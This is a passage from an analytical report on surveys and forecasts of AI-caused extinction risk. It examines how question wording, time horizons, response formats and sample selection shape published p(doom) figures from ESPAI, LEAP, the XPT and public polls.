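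Neither survey measured how likely people thought extinction was. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible can still list three causes, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 15% will leave AI out if three other dangers seem worse. Rethink Priorities makes this point and notes that the median American in its earlier poll gave AI a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 9% is a share of people and the 15% is a probability, so they don't show that Americans are more worried than the British.

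### A 25% chance of what?

Journalists and researchers can also change which outcome a number refers to after someone has given it. In September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei replied, "I really hate that term". He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%. He did not mention extinction or a date in either remark.

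The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future. Amodei was probably simplifying, though he may think such a future is almost impossible. If he was simplifying, the 25% could include outcomes well short of extinction. His earlier estimate, on Logan Bartlett's podcast in 2023, supports this broader reading. He gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and included misuse by people and countries as well as failures of the AI itself.

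Within days, news sites disagreed about which outcome Amodei's 25% referred to. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the number to job losses and security risks in its headline, but later called it the chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took Amodei to mean a mixture of existential risks, serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems society relies on.

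A year later, Axios quoted Amodei's words correctly in a story about the extinction debate, but listed them alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, so a reader could easily assume that both men were talking about the same outcome. Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei had estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades", and linked to the 2025 Axios story. In the answer quoted there, Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor a time period.

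The mistake is understandable, because VandeHei had asked for a p(doom), which the Axios story defined as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei objected to the term, though, and answered in his own words, so we can fairly say that his 25% includes extinction, but not that it is his estimate of the probability of extinction.

The institute's post then compares Amodei's 25% with experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. His figure is more than twelve times the higher of these. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in worry, but his estimate has no deadline and may include disasters that the experts' definition excludes because they kill few people, such as a permanent dictatorship.

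In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate is easier to compare with others because he specified both the outcome and the period.

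## How does the time horizon change the answer?

Hubinger's ten-year limit matters because risk builds up over time. An extinction within ten years is also an extinction within a hundred, so the probability for the longer period must be at least as high. Yet when AI Impacts varied the period in its 2023 survey, researchers' answers hardly changed.

### A century or no limit

AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents its extinction question about "future AI advances" with no deadline, and gave others the same question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

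| | No limit | Within the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,321 | 655 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| Share giving 10% or more | 47% | 41% |

Given the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues published, chance alone would produce a 1.8-point gap between the means about 9% of the time. It would produce a gap as large as the six points in the last row only 1% or 2% of the time. The deadline probably lowered the answers, but not by much. Judging by the means, researchers put almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century.

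They may have believed that. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which would leave about three quarters of the 100-year period for it to do harm. Someone who thinks AI will either destroy humanity soon after it becomes powerful enough or not at all should give almost the same answer with or without the time limit.

But respondents may have paid little attention to the date and written a number that sounded suitably low. In that case they would have said 5% for the next ten years too, and we learn little from the result about the century in particular. Or perhaps the people without a deadline assumed one, such as their grandchildren's lifetimes, so both groups answered much the same question.

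Other results from the survey are mixed on how much attention researchers pay to dates. When AI Impacts asked about two periods side by side, the median researcher saw a 20% chance of an explosive speed-up in global technology within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty. But on the questions about when AI would reach various milestones, Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 of 2,752 people because their probabilities went down as the dates got later. Some of these people may have divided 100% between the dates instead of giving the total probability that AI would reach the milestone by each date.

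Members of the public also give different answers for different periods when asked about several together. In July 2018, a research intern asked 395 Americans on an online marketplace for paid tasks how likely humans were to go extinct from any cause in the next 50, 100 and 500 years.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share answering 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
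| Share answering 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

Some respondents were asked whether humans might "go extinct" and others whether they might "be wiped out". The second phrase sounds more violent, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The time period affected answers much more than the wording did. Still, everybody answered for all three periods, and someone who has just said 1% for fifty years can see that their answer for five hundred years should be higher. They might not have thought about the period at all if they had been asked about only one.

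AI Impacts could test whether researchers ignore the time limit in the question by randomly assigning each one a limit of 10, 30 or 100 years. A median near 5% in the ten-year group would suggest that they do, unless they think a disaster, if it happens, would come within a decade.

### Turning a century into a year

Comparing answers for different periods takes some arithmetic. Let *h* be the chance of extinction in any one year, if humanity has survived until then, and suppose it never changes. The chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance of extinction within *T* years is

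1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

If the risk is the same every year, a 5% risk over a century works out at about 0.05% a year, or 0.5% over ten years. A researcher who gives 5% for the century and 0.5% for the decade is therefore consistent, although the second number sounds ten times as optimistic. Dividing by the number of years works only for small risks. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, not 100%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

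The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the first figure covers about four and a half years and implies a yearly risk of 0.067%. At that rate, the risk would reach 1.6% by 2050 and 4.9% by 2100, which is close to what the experts said. Two other projects' forecasts of the same kind of catastrophe fit a constant risk much less well. One is the 2022 XPT, whose medians the Forecasting Research Institute published for the same three dates. The other is AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, as of September 2026.

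| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk to 2030 | Yearly risk 2031–2050 | Yearly risk 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AI models in AIRO, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

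In every row, the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. The rise after 2030 makes sense if forecasters expect AI to become more powerful. The AI models' estimate of the risk within twelve months is only 0.01%, a small fraction of their average up to 2030. The fall after 2050 could mean that forecasters expect people to have learned to control AI by then, or that forecasters don't raise their estimates enough for a period as long as fifty years.

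When pollsters repeat a question that has a fixed end date, each new answer covers a shorter period. The XPT experts' 0.35% covered about eight years to 2030, and the LEAP experts' 0.3% covered less than five. The yearly risk implied by their answers rose by about half, but a journalist comparing the two percentages might report that experts had become slightly less worried. The two panels had different members, so the rise may not reflect a change of mind either. The phrase "within the next 100 years" keeps the period the same length whenever someone asks.

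The median at each date can also come from a different forecaster, as it does among these three invented ones, so a row may not represent any one person's view.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks only the next few years are dangerous | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Thinks the danger grows steadily | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Thinks the danger comes late | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| Median | 1% | 3% | 15% |

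Each forecaster is consistent, but none holds the view in the bottom row of medians. The median risk rises by two points between 2030 and 2050, while the three forecasters expect it to rise by zero, four and one points. Medians of separate questions therefore need not follow any simple curve, and the near-constant risk in the LEAP row may be a coincidence.

The choice of date also affects how much the speed of AI progress seems to matter. In the same wave, experts forecast the risk of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

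| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the effect of rapid AI progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Rapid progress makes the most difference to the nearest date because it brings the danger forward as well as adding to it. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

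### Asking for a date or for a probability

The risk in a given period also depends on when powerful AI arrives, which AI Impacts asks about in two formats. Respondents give either a probability for each of several years (fixed years) or a year for each of several probabilities (fixed probabilities). Answers in both formats trace a curve of probability over time, and a person with settled views should produce the same curve in either format.

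In the 2023 ESPAI, 837 researchers estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and 875 estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The chance reached 50% at 34 years in the first group and 17 years in the second. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the overall forecast, which moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. The format cannot explain that change, since AI Impacts used both formats each time. But if one survey had used only fixed years and the next only fixed probabilities, the switch could have produced most of the apparent change.

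Nobody has shown why the two formats disagree. Someone unsure about HLMI might naturally write 10%, 30% and 60% for the three dates, which puts the 50% point about 33 years away. The same person might just as naturally write 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities, which puts that point 20 years away. The fixed-probabilities version may also suggest that HLMI is bound to come, because it asks for a year by which HLMI will be 90% likely. Respondents could answer "never", but the question didn't suggest it.

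Some evidence favours fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), tested both formats on 1,147 people, who forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The correlation between people's accuracy in one survey and in a second was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values, which correspond to ESPAI's fixed years. Fixed probabilities are therefore better for identifying who forecasts well. That doesn't make a group's average more accurate, so we can't infer from this result whether 17 years was a better forecast than 34. Fixed probabilities also confused some people, who, for example, gave a lower value for the 75% point than for the 50% point.

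Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate either, so they combined the two with equal weight. They first turned each person's three answers into a curve from the gamma family. These curves start at 0% today and climb towards 100%, and two numbers set how soon and how steeply they climb. They used a computer to find the curve that passes closest to the three answers, which gives a probability for every year in between.

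They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose five people's curves give HLMI by 2047 a probability of 95%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The average is 50%, so 2047 is the group's 50% year, even though only one of the five would have named it. This method works well for people who answer "never". AI Impacts recorded that answer as 100 million years, which would make an average of dates absurdly late, but in an average of curves such a person contributes about 0% to every year of interest. The method works less well for someone who sees a 60% chance of HLMI this century and a 40% chance that it never comes, because a gamma curve has to keep climbing towards 100%.

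### Every task and every job

Changing the milestone affected the answers even more than changing the format. AI Impacts asked some researchers about HLMI, which covers every *task*, and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
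| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. Yet in 2023, researchers put the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. These dates are now mainly of historical interest because the latest are from October 2023, but the gap has appeared in all three surveys.

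Grace and colleagues do not know why answers differed between tasks and occupations, but they suggest several explanations. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would replace people, although both groups were told to consider only what was feasible.

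Earlier questions could also affect the answer. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many apparently had jobs like their own in mind. Someone who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

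The gap also shrinks from 69 years to ten if we compare the dates for a 10% chance instead of a 50% chance. Researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. After that, the average curve for tasks rises 40 points in 20 years, while the curve for occupations takes 79 years to rise as much. When a curve is this shallow, a small difference in probability becomes a large difference in years. If everyone had raised their probability for occupations by five points, the 50% date would have been about ten years earlier, and probably more, because the curve flattens as it rises. The shift in that date from 2164 to 2116 in one year may therefore reflect a fairly modest change of opinion.

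When a question about AI risk has a deadline, people's answers depend partly on when they expect machines to overtake humans. If the question covers the 100 years to 2123, someone who expects this in 2047 has 76 years left in which things could go wrong, while someone who expects it in 2116 has seven. The second person would look far more optimistic even if both considered the machines equally dangerous.

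### Newer dates

In spring 2026, the eighth wave of LEAP included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. Panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

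The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that forecast assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80% (the median answer), so their overall chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%). It reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but leaving out the condition makes the experts' forecast look several years earlier than it was.

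AGI in this sense is easier to reach than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a human worker. Yet the LEAP experts predicted a later date for AGI than the ESPAI researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted for HLMI. This doesn't show that experts now expect slower progress, because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI scientists, and a majority of them might take some years to agree that AGI had arrived.

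The ninth wave used the same two steps for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. If it happened, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. An article that quoted only the 62% would not show that experts thought such an event unlikely in the next five years.

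### Hopeful for five years, worried for a hundred

A person can be optimistic about the near future and pessimistic about the century without contradiction, because more years give more chances for something to go wrong and the yearly risk may also grow. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, which is 3,800 times as high. If the yearly risk were constant, the second figure would be only about ten times the first, so they evidently thought AI would be much more dangerous later than in the 2020s.

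AI's benefits and dangers may come at different times. In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years. Weeks later, the panel's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 5%. Ruth might likewise expect new medicines and cheaper services over the next five years, and think that no AI in that period could kill everyone. She might place 0.1 percentage points of her 8% chance of extinction before 2031 and the rest later. She would then say she is optimistic if asked about the next five years, but worried if asked about the century.

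The opposite pattern is just as coherent. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade but only an 11% chance over the whole century. They think the first few years with very powerful AI will be by far the most dangerous, and they expect humanity to be safe if it gets through them. An analyst who knew only their ten-year answer and assumed a constant yearly risk would get 65% for the century, almost six times their actual estimate. An analyst who knew only the 11% and made the same assumption would get about 1.2% for the next decade, and might conclude that this person is relaxed about the next ten years when they are frightened.

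## How far do results depend on who is asked and who replies?

Two surveys in early 2026 asked about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answers were 25% and about 50%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The questions differed somewhat from ESPAI's, but the respondents differed much more. One survey's respondents were leaders in AI safety, and the other's had come to hear a talk about why advanced AI would kill everyone.

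| Population | Sample | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 1,321 | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 655 | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 59 | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
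| Harvard audience, before a talk | 89 | March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% |
| Harvard audience, after the talk | 89 | March 2026 | As above | None | 60–80% |
| College graduates, mostly from the UK and the US | 912 | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 2% |
| American adults | 2,407 | June 2023 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 15% |

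The outcome and the horizon change from row to row, so the table does not rank the groups by how worried they are. The two samples of the public were asked only about extinction, and the safety leaders' question did not mention AI. The dates also span four years of rapid progress in AI. But differences in the questions cannot explain all of the gaps between groups, because experts and superforecasters in the XPT answered the same question and gave medians of 3% and 0.38%.

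### People who choose to be there

The 59 safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Their mean answer was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in ESPAI.

This group was selected in several ways, since its members had chosen careers in the field, received an invitation, answered the survey, and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. People who look into AI risk and decide that it is negligible mostly work on something else, so a survey of those who stay would find high estimates whether or not the risk is high. The estimates may still be right, since these people have probably spent more time on the arguments than almost anyone. The survey shows what leaders in AI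 safety believe, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the risk is serious.

Respondents didn't all have the same outcome in mind. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Estimates also differ between surveys of safety researchers. According to a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which presents the 2021 survey with the blank box, three earlier anonymous surveys on similar questions had produced notably lower estimates.

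The Harvard audience was also self-selected, since it consisted of people who chose to attend. The organisers advertised the evening mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the Harvard Book Store mailing list. About 180 people came and heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of the book, then a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Half of these people worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. Almost half said they had already heard a great deal about the arguments or knew them at expert level, and only one person had heard nothing.

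| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, from the midpoints of the ranges | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share answering 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

If we use the midpoints of the ranges, the median rose by 20 points and the mean by only six. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to another. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, and none of them moved down. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up.

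The talk probably changed some minds, at least briefly. But nobody surveyed a comparable group that had heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered the second.

Kestin and Soares also included the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Other pollsters had already used the same sentence, so different populations can be compared on identical wording. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Among the people who came to the talk, 93% agreed before it began. The dates differ, and the answer options may too, but either seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between two groups at the same university,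 so the result probably depends heavily on who was asked.

### What the silent 85% could be thinking

ESPAI avoids this kind of selection in its invitations, because AI Impacts invites everyone it can find who has published in certain journals or at certain conferences. Selection enters later, because most of them do not reply. In 2023, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

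It is possible to work out how wrong the results could be in the very worst case. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited reply, and a share *p* of those who reply hold some view. The share of everyone invited who holds it must lie between

*r* × *p* and (*r* × *p*) + (1 − *r*).

In ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. With a response rate (*r*) of 15%, the true share among everyone asked could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the people who didn't reply hold that view, to 91%, if all of them do. The median answer could be anything from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the people asked didn't reply.

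Both ends of this range would require very odd behaviour. For the true share to be 6%, every single researcher who held the view must have replied, along with only one in ten of the others. A more useful calculation asks how much likelier the concerned researchers would have to be to reply. If they are *k* times as likely as the rest, the true share is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*).

| How likely concerned researchers are to reply, compared with the rest | True share giving 10% or more |
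|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% |
| Equally likely | 38% |
| One and a half times as likely | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 17% |

Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, about one in six of those invited would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

We cannot tell from a response rate which row of the table is right. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* posted ten million mock ballots to Americans and got back more than two million, roughly a quarter. The magazine predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win over 60% of the vote. *Why the 1936 Literary Digest Poll Failed* (Squire, 1988) found that both the mailing list and the pattern of replies had favoured Landon, and that the magazine would at least have picked the right winner if everyone had replied. The *Columbus Dispatch*,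 a newspaper, also polled by post and got replies from only about a quarter of the people it wrote to. Yet *Mail Surveys for Election Forecasting?* (Visser et al., 1996) found that its forecasts for Ohio elections missed by 1.6 points on average, compared with 5.2 for telephone polls. The two postal polls differed in who replied, and their accuracy could be checked against election results, but there will be no comparable check on what the AI researchers who didn't reply thought in 2023.

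AI Impacts' 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A 2019 survey of AI researchers got 17%, and the University College London survey got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did as well as could be expected, but the people who replied may still not have been typical.

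### Evidence that narrows the range

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting whether they took part. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The organisers first offered the money to one small group and nothing to another, then paid everyone because the offer brought in substantially more replies. The payment and at least four reminders should have attracted people who would not otherwise have bothered, including those with no strong feelings about AI.

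Few people who began the survey quit when they reached the questions on extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In its FAQ, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all, and so were another 5% who skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

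Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. But they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third, so most of them had probably left before reaching that page.

The organisers also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry replied at 61% of the overall response rate, women at 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. Grace and colleagues write in the journal version that most groups responded at similar rates, which slightly understates the gap for industry.

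These gaps seem to have had little effect on the estimates of extinction risk. The median was 5% in both industry and academia. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America and Europe, so more replies from Asia might have raised the overall result. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up about a tenth of the sample.

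This comparison can detect only bias linked to public facts such as someone's job or country. Two professors of the same age in the same department may disagree completely about AI risk, and the one who dismisses it may be less likely to reply. The gaps still give a rough sense of how large such a bias could be. If views about risk affected replies about as much as working in industry did, the true share in the table would be around 23% to 29% if concerned researchers were more likely to reply, or above 38% if they were less likely to.

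AI Impacts concludes that enthusiasts cannot be responsible for the survey's 5% median probability of extinction or disempowerment. The most direct evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey out of passion for it.

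Dropping enthusiasts from the sample removes their influence on the results, but it does not add the sceptics who never entered it. A researcher who finds the whole subject silly may have given it little thought for that reason, and would be missing from the remaining group too.

People who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. In one of the preprint's tables, 71% of these people and 34% of those who had thought little gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Those figures cannot be right, because elsewhere the preprint reports a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both groups. The medians also fit the results for the whole sample, so they are safer to rely on.

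### The case for doubt

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has questioned whether the people who answer such emails are typical of those who receive them. The doubt is reasonable because recipients could learn about the survey before deciding whether to reply. The invitation named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had received wide press coverage. Many AI researchers know that AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and the 2023 survey received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research.

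AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to reply. Some wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But it argues that few respondents were safety researchers, because only 10.3% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs, and most safety researchers would presumably have chosen that answer.

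If all 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents at 10% or more from 38% to 31%. The share at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

Some researchers also refuse to take part because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few cases, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could be about 10% of the people who did not reply, though she thinks this unlikely. That would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them put the risk below 5%, and the other people who did not reply resembled those who did, the share who put the risk at 5% or more would again be about 53%.

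Making both corrections together lowers the share to a little under half and the median to just below 5%. These assumptions are harsh, since some people with a particular interest in the subject must be optimists, and removing them all leaves out a real part of the field. But the calculation shows that the 5% median is less robust than either correction suggests by itself.

Other evidence counts against a large effect from the organisers' reputation. AI Impacts reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. In 2016, when far fewer people could have recognised the survey, the response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

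The true share giving 10% or more is unlikely to be close to 6% or 91%. A range of roughly 25% to 50% seems fair, though this is a judgement about how people behave, not a calculation. It is much safer to say that at least a substantial minority of published researchers took the danger seriously in 2023 than to say that exactly 38% did.

### Experts by another route

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out whether those who worry about AI know more about AI safety than those who don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

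The respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% had at most heard of the term. The abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

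The causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Recruitment could also have contributed to the result. Fellows in AI safety know the vocabulary and are worried, so adding a few of them to a sample of other researchers creates a correlation even if there is none among the others. Field's percentages imply that there were only about eight safety researchers, but that could be enough to explain much of the correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated. The safety researchers' average agreement that these risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is only a guess, the difference between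 the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.17.

Field could test this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers. Another finding does not depend on them. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the average answer on a five-point scale was 3.95 among academics and 3.71 in industry, compared with 4.71 among safety researchers. Agreement may still be stronger among the people who replied than among AI experts in general. Field acknowledges that experts with an interest in safety may have been more likely to respond.

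Given how it recruited participants, the survey can show that respected researchers may know little about AI safety and that the worried and the unworried see AI differently, but not what share of AI experts belongs to each side. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) has the same limit. It is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Interviews are a good way to learn why people hold their views, but a sample of 25 prominent researchers cannot represent thousands of less prominent ones.

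In a survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle took this as a sign that unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. That conclusion depends more than most on who was invited. A majority would be striking if the organisers invited every author at the main conferences, as AI Impacts does, but if the invitation spread through safety networks, it would show only that people who worry about AI want it to slow down. The response rate matters too, because if only 15% replied, as in ESPAI, and a bare majority of them favoured slowing or stopping, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%.

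The result is hard to compare with ESPAI, where 35% of respondents in 2023 preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. AI Impacts, which ran ESPAI, asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an option. Researchers' opinions may well have also shifted during three years of rapid progress. Without its sampling frame and response rate, the November survey is good evidence that many researchers want to slow down but weak evidence that most do.

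### Panels that anyone can join

To survey the public with a probability sample, pollsters start from a nearly complete list of the population, such as all home addresses, and invite only people they draw from it at random, so nobody can join by volunteering. Many people refuse, so nonresponse bias is still possible, but the pollsters know whom they invited.

People join opt-in panels through advertisements or websites, usually to earn small payments. Pollsters draw samples from these panels, then weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can correct a shortage of old people, but not differences between old people who join online panels and those who don't. It also doesn't correct for respondents who click through at random to collect the money.

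In *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (2024), Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter of Pew Research Center compare an opt-in poll with one of Pew's own. In the opt-in poll, from December 2023, 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel, only 3% of that age group agreed. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

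Careless answers distort a poll most when few people actually hold the view being measured. If 3% of young adults believe the Holocaust is a myth, and about one respondent in six agrees with everything, the poll will show about 20%. If half of the population held a view, the same careless respondents would raise the result only from 50% to about 58%. An opt-in panel's finding that a small minority is certain of extinction from AI therefore deserves much more suspicion than a finding that most people are concerned.

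The typical answer can also differ between opt-in panels. Both samples of the public in the table at the start of this section came from such panels, but one median was 2% and the other 15%. The first group were college graduates, and the second were a cross-section of American adults. The second group also answered after the release of ChatGPT, and only days after the Center for AI Safety had put the words "risk of extinction" on front pages. The gap could be due to either who was asked or when they were asked.

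## Can forecasting research show whose numbers to trust?

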